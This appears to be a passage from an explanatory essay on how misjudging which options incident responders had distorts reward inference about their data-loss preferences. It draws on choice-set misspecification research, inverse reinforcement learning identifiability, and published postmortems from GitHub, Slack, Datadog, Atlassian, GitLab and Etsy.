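The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's performance. The average in B3 is high because of a few severe failures, the worst with a regret of 24.7, compared with maximums of 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. With only 24 pairs per class, the exact average in B3 doesn't mean much, but the researchers can explain why the severe failures happened.

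The robot makes its worst errors when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. In one example, the person had only two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained this route and others that were shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted to cross lava and take a long time. In fact, the person wanted to avoid lava and arrive quickly. In B2, the person's choice can't be the worst option in the assumed set if they had a real choice, because that set also includes whatever they turned down. In the B2 version of the example, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but still thought they liked long routes.

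Freedman and colleagues also measured the robot's confidence using entropy, which is higher when a belief is more spread out. The robot was overconfident by 0.256 on average in A1 and underconfident by the same amount in A2. It tended to be underconfident in B2 too, so adding unavailable options generally made it less confident. That pattern may not hold for outages. In the running example, adding read-only mode makes the learner more confident after a failover and less confident after a repair.

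Real people don't consider random sets of options, as the researchers acknowledge, so they also tested a more realistic bias. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava entirely and never reached the goal. When the person demonstrated a long route through lava, the robot treated this as a rejection of the lava-free one. This mistake caused a regret of 0.666. Responders could easily have a similar bias. A team that thinks only of ways to restore the whole service might overlook read-only mode, and a learner might then infer that the team had considered and rejected it.

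### The same errors in a database outage

Suppose the team in the running example has never heard of read-only mode, so it chooses from {F, R}, while the learner assumes it chooses from all three options. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the team always picks its best option.

If w is 2, the team fails over and the learner infers that w is below 4. This is true, and it is more precise than the upper bound of 16 that the team's real options would support. The error belongs to class A2, because failing over is the best of the three options at this w. An agent that uses the learner's estimate will correctly fail over in the next such outage.

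If w is 10, the team still fails over and the learner draws the same conclusion, which is now false. Read-only mode would have been best, so this is a B2 error. An agent that infers that w is 2 and fails over when it could use read-only mode does no better than one that copies the recorded fix. With either agent, the team loses the equivalent of 30 minutes of downtime.

The learner's assumption and the observed choice were the same in both cases. Whether the error was harmless depended on w, the quantity the learner was meant to infer.

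A B3 error requires a different mistake about the options. Let w be 20. Failing over is then worth −110 and repairing in place is worth −90, so the team repairs in place. The postmortem doesn't mention failover, which the team ruled out early, but one of its follow-up tasks is to set up read-only mode. A learner that builds its list of options from the postmortem assumes {R, O}. Neither option loses any data, but the repair means 90 minutes of downtime and O means 30. If the learner is also estimating whether the team likes or dislikes downtime, it infers that the team prefers longer outages.

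A learner that assumes the team dislikes downtime can't make that mistake. It has to treat the repair as a slip, which has a probability of about 0.25% when β is 0.1, whatever the value of w. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots could look for such implausible combinations and check the choice set with the person. This would catch the error when w is 20 but not when w is 10, because failing over then looks like a sensible choice by a team with a low w.

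In the grid experiment, the average regrets in A1 and A2 cancel out exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions they must. A team with a w of 2 illustrates why, because it chooses failover with or without read-only mode. Suppose that half the time the team has two options and the learner assumes three, and the other half the team has three and the learner assumes two. The learner gains as much from its mistake in one case as it loses in the other, so its expected regret is zero.

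The proof requires each pair of actual and assumed choice sets to be as likely as the same pair swapped. The person must also make the same choice from either set, and the robot must update by the Boltzmann formula and then maximise expected reward. Incident records are unlikely to meet the first condition, because an analyst who relies on postmortems will mostly leave out real options, and one who lists everything technically possible will mostly add unavailable ones. They are also unlikely to meet the second, since a team with a w of 10 would choose differently if it had read-only mode.

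### Whether to assume more options or fewer

Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest erring towards a large assumed set, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. Their figures give this only weak support. Adding unavailable options improved results by 0.04 on average when the best option was in both sets, but worsened them by 0.228 when it wasn't. Leaving out available options worsened them by only 0.04. Leaving out the best option would be worse, but then the person would choose it and the robot would detect the error.

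Enlarging the assumed set also doesn't correct the learner that infers a preference for downtime. If it assumes {F, R, O} instead of {R, O}, the team still seems to have chosen 90 minutes of downtime over 30. A preference for downtime would also explain why the team turned down a ten-minute failover, even if the team didn't care about lost data, so the learner doesn't infer that w is above 16, as the choice actually shows. Removing read-only mode from the assumed set works better, because the learner then infers nothing from {R} and the correct bound from {F, R}.

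Economists who work with logit models give the opposite advice on the same question. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, explain that leaving out real options can be harmless because the relative odds of any two options don't depend on which others are available. At a β of 0.1, a team with a w of 10 is 20 times as likely to fail over as to repair, whether or not it has read-only mode. An analyst who is sure only that teams could fail over or repair can drop the outages in which they did something else and estimate w from the rest.

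The same justification doesn't apply to adding an unavailable option. The learner's probability for the observed choice is then the correct probability multiplied by π, the probability that the team would have picked one of its real options from the whole assumed set. With a w of 10, π is 0.05, which is why the probability of a failover fell from 0.95 to 0.05 earlier. With a w of 2, π is 0.73. Because the error makes failovers look much less likely at high values of w, it pushes the estimate of w down, and more data doesn't correct it.

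Crawford and colleagues measured this bias by simulating 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options, with a true preference weight of 2. The estimate was almost exactly right when everyone had all five options. It was too low when the researchers assumed five options but some people had fewer. The estimate was 0.22 too low when 10% of people lacked one option at random, 0.72 when half lacked one, and 1.14 when 30% lacked three.

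Letting the weight vary between people partly hid the problem. When 10% of the simulated people lacked their favourite option, this more flexible model estimated the average weight about right but also estimated large differences between people with identical preferences. An analyst of incident records could likewise conclude that teams disagree about data loss when they only had different options.

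Assuming the wrong options can also distort estimates of how much people would value a change. In *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015) simulated people who ignore any option that fails a cutoff, much as a runbook might rule out failover when lag exceeds a limit. Models that ignored or misdescribed the cutoffs underestimated this value by 30–50%.

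Leaving options out is not always safe either. Guevara stresses that the analyst must either be equally likely to end up with the same shortened list whichever option on it the person chose, or correct for the difference. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, changed their method of building lists from past purchases because the original method broke this condition.

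Reward inference could also go wrong with postmortems. Suppose that teams with a w of 10 always have all three options, but their reports mention read-only mode only when they used it. A learner that takes the available options from each report gets no examples of teams rejecting read-only mode, so it overestimates how good that option is. If β is fixed at its true value of 0.1, the estimate of w settles at about 13.5 instead of 10, and adding more reports doesn't correct it.

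The correction also changed the estimate in real data on chocolate that people bought to eat outside the home. The average price coefficient was −1.740 when the researchers assumed that everyone considered every product, and −0.600 when they counted only products that the person had bought in the previous 12 months. The longer list gave a larger estimate here but a smaller one in the simulations, so an analyst may not be able to guess the direction of the error.

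A useful check is to shorten the list and see whether the estimate changes. Replacing the complete list with past purchases significantly changed the price estimate for 78% of the chocolate buyers. Cutting the purchase window from 12 months to 11 did so for only 34%, which suggests that most people did consider what they had bought in the past year. An incident analyst could estimate w with and without read-only mode on the list. A large change would suggest that some teams never had that mode.

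When estimating w, then, it is better to list only options the analyst can show the team had. An analyst who can't name any rejected option can still use bounds based on a minimum number of options.

### Other mistaken assumptions about behaviour

The choice set is one of several things a learner has to assume. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines more generally which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

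Learning the model of behaviour from the same data doesn't easily solve the problem. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann on learners that try to infer both the reward and how people act on it. If such a learner is designed to select the simplest overall explanation, some degenerate solutions will always fit the data but get the reward wrong.

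A record can also lack information that the decision-maker had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this can make good decisions look bad, for example in healthcare. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. Similarly, an analyst puzzled by a team that chose repair over read-only mode could work out how bad the team must have expected read-only mode to be for that choice to make sense. They must have expected it to be at least as bad as 90 minutes of downtime, which is plausible if the service is as useless without writes as Microsoft's was.

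### When the options are right and the reward is still ambiguous

Even with the correct choice set and model of behaviour, a learner may be unable to settle on one reward function. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, note that infinitely many reward functions can explain an expert's behaviour, no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. They propose grading reward functions by how close to optimal the expert's behaviour would be under each one. If a team fails over and the learner assumes all three options, the choice is 5 minutes short of optimal at a w of 5 and 30 minutes short at a w of 10. The grades also depend on the assumed options, since the same choice is optimal at both values of w if the learner assumes {F, R}.

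The running example leaves out much of the ambiguity, because w is the only unknown in its utility formula. Real incidents have several steps, and a learner may not know which step a penalty belongs to. Suppose a team that fails over must later fail back (return to the repaired primary). With a w of 10, an up-front reward function might assign −60 to failing over and 0 to failing back, while a deferred one might assign −10 and −50. Both total −60, so they predict the same choices.

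Researchers call this kind of change reward shaping. It works for any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each state of the system:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

Here r is the original reward for taking action a in state s, and r′ is the new one. E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ in the next state, and γ (gamma) is the discount on future rewards. The up-front version becomes the deferred one when γ is 1 and Φ is −50 while the system runs on the replica and zero otherwise. Kang shows that shaping never changes behaviour in the Boltzmann model. The reverse also holds, by a result Kang credits to earlier work, so two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in the same environment can differ only by shaping.

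The two versions can lead an agent to different choices when the environment changes. Suppose the company upgrades the replica so that it can take over permanently, and nobody has to fail back. The up-front version still assigns failing over a penalty of 60, so an agent would choose read-only mode, which has a penalty of 30. The deferred version assigns failing over a penalty of 10, so an agent would fail over and lose five minutes of users' data.

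Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance, such as setting the reward for failing back to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", since a model with the wrong value can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do in a new environment. Their warning is the more relevant point for an agent that will work on systems engineers keep changing.

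Observing the same people in a second environment can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Outages before and after the replica upgrade might provide two such environments, but only if the analyst knows which options the operators had in each.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits the data and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across them. Most existing methods instead pick one of these functions arbitrarily and act as if it were the true one.

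This works well in the running example if the choice set is right. A learner that knows the team failed over from {F, R} can infer only that w is between 0 and 16. If an agent now has all three options, failing over could be 60 minutes worse than the best option (if w is 16), while read-only mode could be at most 20 minutes worse (if w is 0). The agent should therefore use read-only mode.

The guarantee fails if the learner wrongly assumes that the team had all three options. The learner then keeps only values of w up to 4, and for all of these, failing over is at least as good as the alternatives. The agent therefore fails over with a calculated worst-case loss of zero, but it loses 30 if w is actually 10.

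### Telling a rule from a dislike

A learner may also know that an option was technically possible but misread why the team avoided it. Suppose two teams have outages that match the running example, except that the replica's lag varies. A cautious team has a w of 20 and no rules about failover. Failing over with a lag of L minutes costs it 10 + 20L, and read-only mode costs it 30, so it prefers failover only when the lag is under a minute. A rule-bound team has a w of 1, but its runbook forbids failover when the lag is a minute or more. Without the rule, it would fail over at any lag up to 20 minutes.

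The two teams behave identically in these outages, so a learner that isn't given the rule can't distinguish them. It could easily assign both a w of 20, which is far too high for the rule-bound team.

The two teams choose differently when the alternatives get worse. If read-only mode counted as 60 minutes of downtime instead of 30, the cautious team would accept a lag of up to two and a half minutes, while the rule-bound team would still accept no more than one. To tell a rule from a dislike, an analyst needs either a copy of the runbook or outages with different stakes. Even then, a strict rule looks the same as a very large penalty until the stakes are high enough for someone to break it.

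An agent that mistakes the rule for a w of 20 will break it in a bad enough outage. If the best alternative takes 90 minutes, for example, the agent will fail over to a replica up to four minutes behind. If it instead mistakes the cautious team's dislike for a rule, it will wait out those 90 minutes even when the replica is barely a minute behind, although the team would consider failing over only about as bad as a 30-minute outage.

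An analyst estimating w can treat forbidden and unknown options alike, because neither belongs in the denominator. An agent must distinguish them, because it should use a read-only switch that the responders had never heard of but generally shouldn't use a failover that the company has banned.

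## What published incident reports say about rejected options

Published reports are the cheapest place to look for options that a team really turned down. The collection that Maguire and Nash searched is called the VOID, and Nash created it in 2021. Maguire and Nash looked for words that might point to a tradeoff, with these results:

| Search term | Results |
|---|---|
| tradeoff | 2 |
| sacrifice | 2 |
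| rollback / roll back | 60 / 10 |
| revert / reverted | 70 / 45 |
| disable / disabled | 101 / 65 |
| data loss | 18 |
| restoring backup | 2 |

Their finding that organisations seldom discuss tradeoffs in public is based on this search. The more common words mostly describe actions, and phrases such as "we rolled back" and "we failed over" leave the alternatives unclear.

All of these counts are low for a collection of more than 10,000 reports. The VOID includes tweets, status pages and news articles as well as full postmortems, so many entries are probably too short to describe a recovery. Counting only full postmortems would be more informative.

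A keyword search also misses tradeoffs that people describe in other words. Slack (2022) explained in a short status post that limiting new connections kept some people out of its messaging service but kept it working for those already connected. The post doesn't use the word "tradeoff". GitHub's 2018 analysis spells it "trade-offs", and the passage on putting data integrity first doesn't use the word in any spelling.

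Maguire and Nash add that these discussions happen inside companies. Their result is therefore about what companies publish, and responders may well have weighed options that companies never published.

### Four reports that mention a tradeoff

Maguire and Nash picked out four reports as likely examples. The one from Facebook describes a decision the company made before its 2021 outage. Facebook had hardened its systems against intruders, which slowed the recovery, and its head of infrastructure judged the extra security worth the delay. The other three, from Slack, Datadog and Reddit, describe choices responders made during an outage.

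*Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* (Nolan, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) describes a morning when an overloaded database stopped many people from connecting to Slack. Each Slack app fetches a lot of data when it starts, and these requests were causing errors for people who were already connected. The responders limited how many apps could start. They knew this would lock out most people who weren't yet connected, but they expected nearly normal service for people already online.

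This account covers the action, its drawbacks and its purpose, and Nolan, as the incident commander, was well placed to give it. But it doesn't name a rejected option. Nolan and colleagues call the limit the best mitigation available at the time, which implies there were others. The word "alternative" in their report refers to a different design for storing the data, not to another mitigation.

Comparing the limit with doing nothing, the obvious alternative, shows little about how Slack weighed the two groups of users. Apps were already failing to start, and the database would not recover unless load dropped. A team that cared equally about both groups would have imposed the limit, and a team that cared more about the users who were locked out might have done so too.

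Datadog, which sells monitoring software, published several posts titled *2023-03-08 Incident* about an outage in which it lost 60% of its computing capacity. In one of them, Lê-Quôc (2023), the chief technology officer, says that the first priority was to restore live data, ahead of historical data. Lê-Quôc also ranks live data that customers are watching above other live data.

Only the first of these priorities clearly guided the responders. Datadog announced on its status page during the outage that live data would come first. The finer ranking appears under lessons learned, where Datadog says it heard this from customers and will take it into account in future. Maguire and Nash's slide joins the two passages with an ellipsis, which makes them look like a single policy.

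Neither passage mentions a plan that the responders rejected. Restoring historical data first is an obvious candidate, but the responders didn't strictly have to choose between historical and live data. Datadog added enough capacity to process both at once, and most of its products handled them in separate systems. The responders also may not have fully controlled the order, since Datadog later explained that queues that process data in sequence could delay live data.

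We can infer more from the order in which Datadog repaired its regions, because it had a short list of regions and couldn't staff every repair at once. De Vesine (2023), in another post, explains that engineers started with the European region, where the damage was most obvious and the working day had begun. They added the main American region when they had enough people. Some of the American region's services had seemed to recover by themselves, so the engineers realised only later that it was in worse shape. Their choice reflects what they believed at the time, so it doesn't show that they valued European customers more.

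In the clearest sacrifice in the series, Datadog gave up some of its own monitoring data during an outage it was trying to diagnose. Bernaille (2023) explains a gap in a graph by saying that the company ran short of capacity and put its customers' traffic ahead of its own. None of Maguire and Nash's search terms would have found that explanation.

Reddit was down for 314 minutes on 14 March 2023, after an upgrade to the system that runs its software went wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages* describes the central decision as whether to try a fix on the spot or do a lengthy restore. In the passage that Maguire and Nash quote, an engineer recalls that after more than two hours the team was running low on ideas, so it made "the hard call" to restore from backup. The team rejected the option of continuing to look for a fix. The engineer explains why but doesn't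 state a priority.

A delay like Reddit's can be evidence of operators' preferences. Suppose the responders in the running example first expect a 40-minute repair and choose it over failing over, which puts w above 6. Forty minutes later the database is still broken, they expect to need another 90 minutes, and they fail over. That puts w below 16, so one incident gives both a lower and an upper limit. The calculation requires both forecasts, and it assumes that the responders had failover in mind from the start and didn't see the repair as a quick attempt they could abandon.

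### Reports that name what the team turned down

GitHub's 2018 analysis names two rejected options. One was to move the databases back to the East Coast, which would have put about 40 minutes of writes at risk. If the engineers expected that rejecting this option would add the equivalent of five hours of downtime, accepting those 300 minutes to protect 40 minutes of writes would put w above 7.5. GitHub doesn't report what the engineers expected when they decided, so readers can't calculate the real bound.

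The other rejected option was to leave certain background jobs running. GitHub paused the jobs that notify other services of changes and build users' web pages, because they might have jeopardised data it had already received. GitHub mentions that the response team later discussed how to proceed when the database copies were falling further behind, but doesn't report what anyone proposed.

Atlassian (2022) gives much more detail about a choice between two recovery methods. A faulty script had deleted the sites of 775 customers. The first method created a new site for each deleted one, which involved about 70 steps and took about 48 hours per batch. At that rate, restoring everyone would have taken three weeks. Four days into the outage, engineers proposed reusing the old site identifiers, which reduced the process to 30-odd steps and about 12 hours per site. Atlassian also lists the drawbacks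 of switching, such as having to adapt scripts and run both methods side by side.

All this detail reveals little about Atlassian's priorities. The second method was faster and apparently no worse for customers' data, so a team with any w would have switched once it thought of the method. Atlassian writes much less about a more revealing decision, which was to restore most of the databases to a point five minutes before the deletion. It considered that point safe for keeping the databases consistent with one another. It doesn't mention a later restore point that would have saved more data, or how long restoring to one would have taken.

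The clearest list of rejected options comes from a GitLab incident that users never noticed. GitLab, which hosts software projects, discovered that the certificates on some of its servers had expired and that it couldn't renew them in the usual way. Any break in the existing connections could have taken down the site. The engineers turned off certificate checking. In GitLab's *RCA* (root cause analysis), they list three other solutions they had explored, all ways of installing new certificates, and explain that these took similar effort and carried the same risk.

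GitLab's *The Consul outage that never happened* (2019) presents the case as a success. The engineers had about two days to troubleshoot and plan, which is more time than most responders get. Yet even this report doesn't estimate the potential harm of running without certificate checks, so a reader can't tell how GitLab weighed security against the risk of an outage.

Microsoft's report on its 2018 VSTS outage likewise gives reasons for rejecting two options. More recent reports aren't obviously more informative. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025) describes Heroku's report on a 2025 outage, which took 23 hours to resolve, as long but lacking in specifics. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub CTO's post on availability* (2026) discusses a tradeoff behind a recent GitHub outage. GitHub had begun refreshing its stored copies of user settings every 2 hours instead of every 12 so people would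 get a new AI model sooner, but this put more load on the database. Like Facebook's security measures, that decision came before the outage.

### What templates and datasets have room for

Many engineers write postmortems by filling in a template. In *Ditch the Template*, Nolan (2022) lists the headings of one based on Google's first SRE book. Neither that template nor Google's Shakespeare example has a heading for options the team turned down. To show the weakness of such forms, Nolan fills one in for the film *Jurassic Park*. The entry under "resolution" is that the Costa Rican military bombed the island, so readers learn how the incident ended but not what choices anyone faced.

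In a 2019 article for ACM Queue, J. Paul Reed collected incident review templates from across the industry. The most common elements were a summary, a basic timeline and a list of follow-up tasks. Reed also cites survey data in which 91% of respondents said the core purpose of a review was to record those tasks. An engineer looking for ways to prevent the next outage has little reason to record a recovery option that the team rejected.

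Some companies record more. Reed spent three months observing 12 engineers at a company whose reviews covered how people had understood the system during an incident and how that affected their decisions. Developers there used the documents to explain past decisions when the people involved had forgotten their reasons. Records like these could help an analyst reconstruct a choice set, but this company's were internal.

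GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* includes a more promising question than most templates, about how the team worked out how to reduce the impact. The engineers described finding and reinstalling the missing component but mentioned no alternatives. In the certificate case, they listed the rejected solutions in the summary because the form had no better place for them.

Researchers who turn reports into datasets tend to leave out even more. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects reports from five cloud systems to test how well language models predict causes and fixes. It records each incident's title, summary, impact, root cause, mitigation, updates, severity, status and timing. It has no field for options considered, but the researchers kept the original wording, so a rejected option could still appear in the mitigation text.

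They also cut anything in the summaries that gave away the cause or the fix, since the models were supposed to predict these. GitLab's certificate analysis isn't in the dataset, but this step could remove a passage like its list of rejected solutions.

Adding a field for rejected options might be difficult. Two people labelled each report, and Tran and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the summary, cause and mitigation, the scores were about 0.9 for the Microsoft and Google reports but about 0.63 for those from GitHub and Atlassian. If trained readers disagree about which sentences describe the fix, they would probably disagree more about which ones describe a fix the team considered and rejected.

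Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, collected 3,087 reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The ten fields they extracted cover the service, location, timing, symptoms and cause, but not what the responders did. An analyst using only those fields couldn't tell which option the team chose, let alone which ones it rejected. The original Amazon reports averaged 151 words, which leaves little room to describe deliberation either.

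Summarising a report can also obscure a decision's drawbacks. BYU's *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22*, an entry in an incident database, lists the limit on starting apps under "mitigation" and the failure of newly started apps to connect under "impact". Someone who reads only the entry could easily miss that the responders had knowingly accepted part of that impact.

### "Should have" and "could have"

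Reviewers know how the incident ended, and their templates usually include a question about what the team could improve. Sentences with "should have" or "could have" are often responses to that question, and many describe options identified in hindsight.

Atlassian, for example, writes that it should have informed the wider public much earlier. It explains that it had put direct contact with affected customers first, although the script had also deleted many of their contact details. This is evidence that the company prioritized direct contact during the outage. But its later judgment that it should have informed the public earlier doesn't establish that anyone proposed a public announcement in the first days.

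People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. Nolan and colleagues warn that their own account of the Slack outage can make events look inevitable. The same bias can make an option look obvious. Readers of the running example know the repair took 90 minutes, so read-only mode seems like something any competent team would have considered. But a team that expected a ten-minute repair may never have looked for an alternative.

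"Could have" sometimes introduces an option that people considered during the incident, rather than one they saw only in hindsight. The GitLab engineers who dealt with the certificates wrote that they could have handed the work from the Asia-Pacific shift to colleagues in Europe, but decided to keep it with the people who had done the troubleshooting. The handover was therefore probably a considered option. A sensible default is to treat "should have" and "could have" as hindsight unless the writer also describes someone weighing the option or deciding against it during the incident.

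### Why companies leave rejected options out

The public version of a report is often less complete than a private one. De Vesine says Datadog's staff compiled hundreds of pages of internal analysis within days of the outage. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* notes that Microsoft's preliminary report on an Exchange Online outage seemed accessible only to customers, while an executive posted an abridged version publicly.

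Publishing a rejected option can be awkward because it shows customers, and perhaps their lawyers, that the company knew of a way to spare them some harm and decided against it. One participant in Maguire and Nash's vignette study was worried about liability, so legal caution is a plausible reason for leaving options out, though not a documented one in these cases. Reputation matters too. Atlassian's chief executives open their report by saying they are working to regain customers' trust, and Nolan reminds engineers that an incident report isn't a sales pitch.

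Blameless writing, which avoids faulting individuals, can hide who made a decision, and an analyst needs to know that to work out whose choice set matters. In its template, GitLab tells writers that a root cause can never be a person and suggests replacing names with terms such as "engineer on-call". But blameless writing may also make reports more complete, because Google warns that people who fear public shaming may cover up important facts. When an executive insists that someone must have known a change was a bad idea, Google suggests that the reviewer ask what warning signs people might have dismissed, and why. A similar question about recovery options would reveal some that the team rejected.

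Companies may also be more willing to publish a rejected option when rejecting it makes them look careful. GitHub and Microsoft both described rejecting options that would have put customers' data at risk. A company that knowingly lost data to restore service sooner has less reason to explain what else it could have done.

This could bias an analyst who uses only the reports that name a rejected option. Suppose half the teams in the running example have a w of 2 and half have a w of 20, and all choose from {F, R}. The first group fails over and writes only "we failed over". The second group repairs in place and explains that it refused to lose data. The analyst would then see only teams with a w above 16, and might conclude that every team values its data highly.

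## Recovering dropped options from chat logs and timelines

Responders write chat messages before they know how an incident will end, and mostly without customers or lawyers in mind. A company's internal chat logs should therefore be less selective than its published postmortems. They are harder to read, though, because people write them to get work done and assume that their colleagues can see what they see. Without that shared context, a message such as "Hold off for now" is nearly meaningless a month later.

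### Process tracing

Researchers who study work in cockpits and control rooms deal with this by comparing several records of the same event, a method called process tracing. They try to establish which signals people could have seen, which they noticed, how they interpreted them and what they meant to do. David Woods describes the method in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993) and lists seven sources: direct observation, records of what information people looked up, records of their actions, measurements of the system, conversation within the team, participants' later reports, and comments from other experts.

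Outages start without warning, so researchers can rarely watch one from the beginning. But online services automatically record much of what happens. Alerts and monitoring data show the state of the system, access logs show which dashboards people opened, and change records show what they did and when. Chat logs show what people told one another, and interviews can fill some of the gaps.

Combining these records can change what a choice implies. Suppose the chat log in the running example contains only "failing over now". If the access log shows that the incident commander had just opened the graph of the replica's lag, the commander probably knew the switch would lose five minutes of writes. If nobody opened the graph or mentioned the lag, the commander may have believed the replica was up to date. Failing over would then have looked best at any w, so the choice would not constrain w.

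Woods separates conversation that is part of the work from commentary about the work. Chat during an outage is part of the work, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it shares a weakness that Woods describes in studies that ask people to think aloud. Talking is an extra task, and people may drop it when they are busiest, which is often when the researcher most wants to hear from them. Typing also competes with other work, so a chat log may contain the least detail around the hardest decision.

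Collecting the data can also interfere with the work. SNAFUcatchers, a consortium that includes Etsy, IBM and Ohio State University, held a workshop in 2017 where engineers presented incidents they had handled. In one incident, a company had installed a program that recorded every command typed on a server, partly to provide timelines for later reviews. When the logging system became blocked, every command hung while the program tried to record it, and even listing the files in a directory took minutes.

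None of these records directly shows what a person intended. Investigators fill the gaps by assuming that people acted reasonably given their knowledge, goals and limited time. Woods argues that this assumption usually leaves someone who knows the field with one or very few plausible interpretations.

That assumption can be circular for an analyst who wants to estimate w. Suppose a team repairs the database in place and the log doesn't show why. An investigator who believes the engineers care about data might conclude that they considered failing over and rejected it. The analyst then takes the rejected failover as proof that w is above 16, meaning that the engineers care about data. Evidence that an option was in the choice set has to come from a source such as a message or a page view, rather than a guess about what the team wanted.

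Even a careful reconstruction is provisional. Woods calls it a fictional story, which people can trust more if it accounts for all the known facts but which a later investigator may have to rewrite.

### What the Etsy study recovered

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) applied process tracing to an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, on 4 December 2014. Soon after 1 p.m., during the holiday shopping season, the personalised homepage stopped loading properly and the site began showing a generic list of popular items instead. Five infrastructure engineers and three product engineers worked on the problem. Allspaw used transcripts from several IRC (text-chat) channels, alerts, logs of the graphs engineers had opened, and the times of their code changes. He also interviewed the engineers, using cues from the event to prompt their memories.

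The cause was a closed shop linked from a post on Etsy's blog, which was featured in a module in the homepage's sidebar. Whenever the homepage loaded, the site requested the shop's data and got an error. The site didn't cache such errors, so it repeated the full request each time. The engineers traced the problem to the blog about half an hour after the first reports.

Allspaw divided the engineers' activities into diagnosis, coordination and disturbance management (limiting the harm while still looking for the cause). The engineers discussed five hypotheses about the cause. The study also examines five episodes of coordination, three about what to do and two about what was wrong.

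| Time | What the engineers discussed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1:19 | turning off the sidebar | action |
| 1:24 | whether a featured shop was the cause | diagnosis |
| 1:36 | whether the blog module was the cause instead | diagnosis |
| about 1:40 | unpublishing the blog post | action |
| 1:49 | turning the sidebar back on without the blog module | action |

The sidebar discussion looks like the most promising evidence of a tradeoff. In the conference talk *Whispers in Chaos*, Reed (2018) reproduces the thesis page that describes it. Someone suggested loading the homepage without its sidebar, using a switch the team had built for this situation. The others agreed, and a product engineer began making the change.

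The engineers therefore accepted the proposed action and rejected leaving the sidebar on. Their choice suggests, unsurprisingly, that they preferred a homepage with no sidebar to one that barely loaded. In the other two discussions of actions, the team also did what someone had proposed.

The team may have had a second reason to turn off the sidebar. As Allspaw explains, an action that limits a fault's effects can also produce information about the fault. If the engineers wanted to see whether the errors would stop, turning off the sidebar had value to them beyond restoring service. An analyst who counted only the effect on users would misjudge the tradeoff.

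A more informative rejected option was waiting for automated tests to finish before changing the live site. Twice, the engineers went ahead without waiting. They relied on colleagues to review the changes and accepted some risk of making things worse in order to end the outage sooner. An analyst could detect the skipped wait from the times of the changes and the tests, even if nobody mentioned it.

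Allspaw also surveyed 32 engineers about waiting for tests. In a reply that Reed reproduces, one said the decision depends on the size of the change and of the outage. This engineer was more likely to wait when the code was new than when restoring a version that had already run on the site. So at least some engineers considered waiting. To estimate how much risk they would accept for each minute saved, an analyst would need to know how long they expected the tests to take and how likely they thought a failure was.

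### A rejected diagnosis is not a rejected action

Responders dismiss many ideas in incident chat, but a large share of these are diagnoses. If one engineer asks whether the network is at fault and another replies that it's working normally, they have ruled out an explanation based on evidence, and would have done so whatever their w. If one proposes failing over and another objects that it would lose too much data, they have weighed an action by its consequences, which does help an analyst estimate w.

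A short message can be hard to classify. Allspaw's map of the Etsy hypotheses, which Reed also reproduces, includes the entry "disable a CDN?" (a content delivery network, which keeps copies of a website's content close to its users). The entry could mean that someone suspected that a disabled CDN was causing the trouble, or that someone wanted to disable one. The map has about a dozen entries, while the usual summary has five hypotheses, perhaps because the map lists variations separately.

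Researchers who traced four incidents from the SNAFUcatchers database made dismissed ideas much easier to see. They worked mainly from IRC and Slack logs and questioned people who knew the incidents. For each incident they drew a timeline with the engineers' hypotheses at the top, the strange behaviour the engineers noticed in the middle, and their interventions and questions at the bottom. Red outlines mark hypotheses the engineers disproved, and black outlines mark those they judged irrelevant. A "line of commitment" separates the hypotheses the engineers acted on from the rest.

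One of the four incidents began before dawn, when a company's website, search and monitoring all became slow. The engineers switched to another group of servers early on, in case the fault affected only one group, but soon abandoned that idea. Some blamed memcache, which keeps frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network. A network engineer with access to better measurements ruled out memcache. The cause was a recent change that sent backups from one data centre to the other, which used up the capacity of the connection between them. The team decided to undo the change.

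In another incident, some requests disappeared without reaching any server. The engineers removed a group of test machines, which didn't help. Eventually a network engineer found an old rule sending traffic to a machine that no longer existed. The engineers removed rules without being sure what would happen, so committing to an action didn't mean that they were confident in a hypothesis.

These diagrams show well how engineers search for a cause, but they reveal little about rejected actions, which are different from hypotheses that nobody acted on. The researchers' categories covered events, hypotheses, revised beliefs, interventions and the engineers' general stance, but there was no separate category for interventions that someone proposed and the team declined. In the backup incident, an analyst who knows that the team dismissed memcache as the cause still doesn't know whether anyone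 suggested stopping the backups sooner and going without them for a while.

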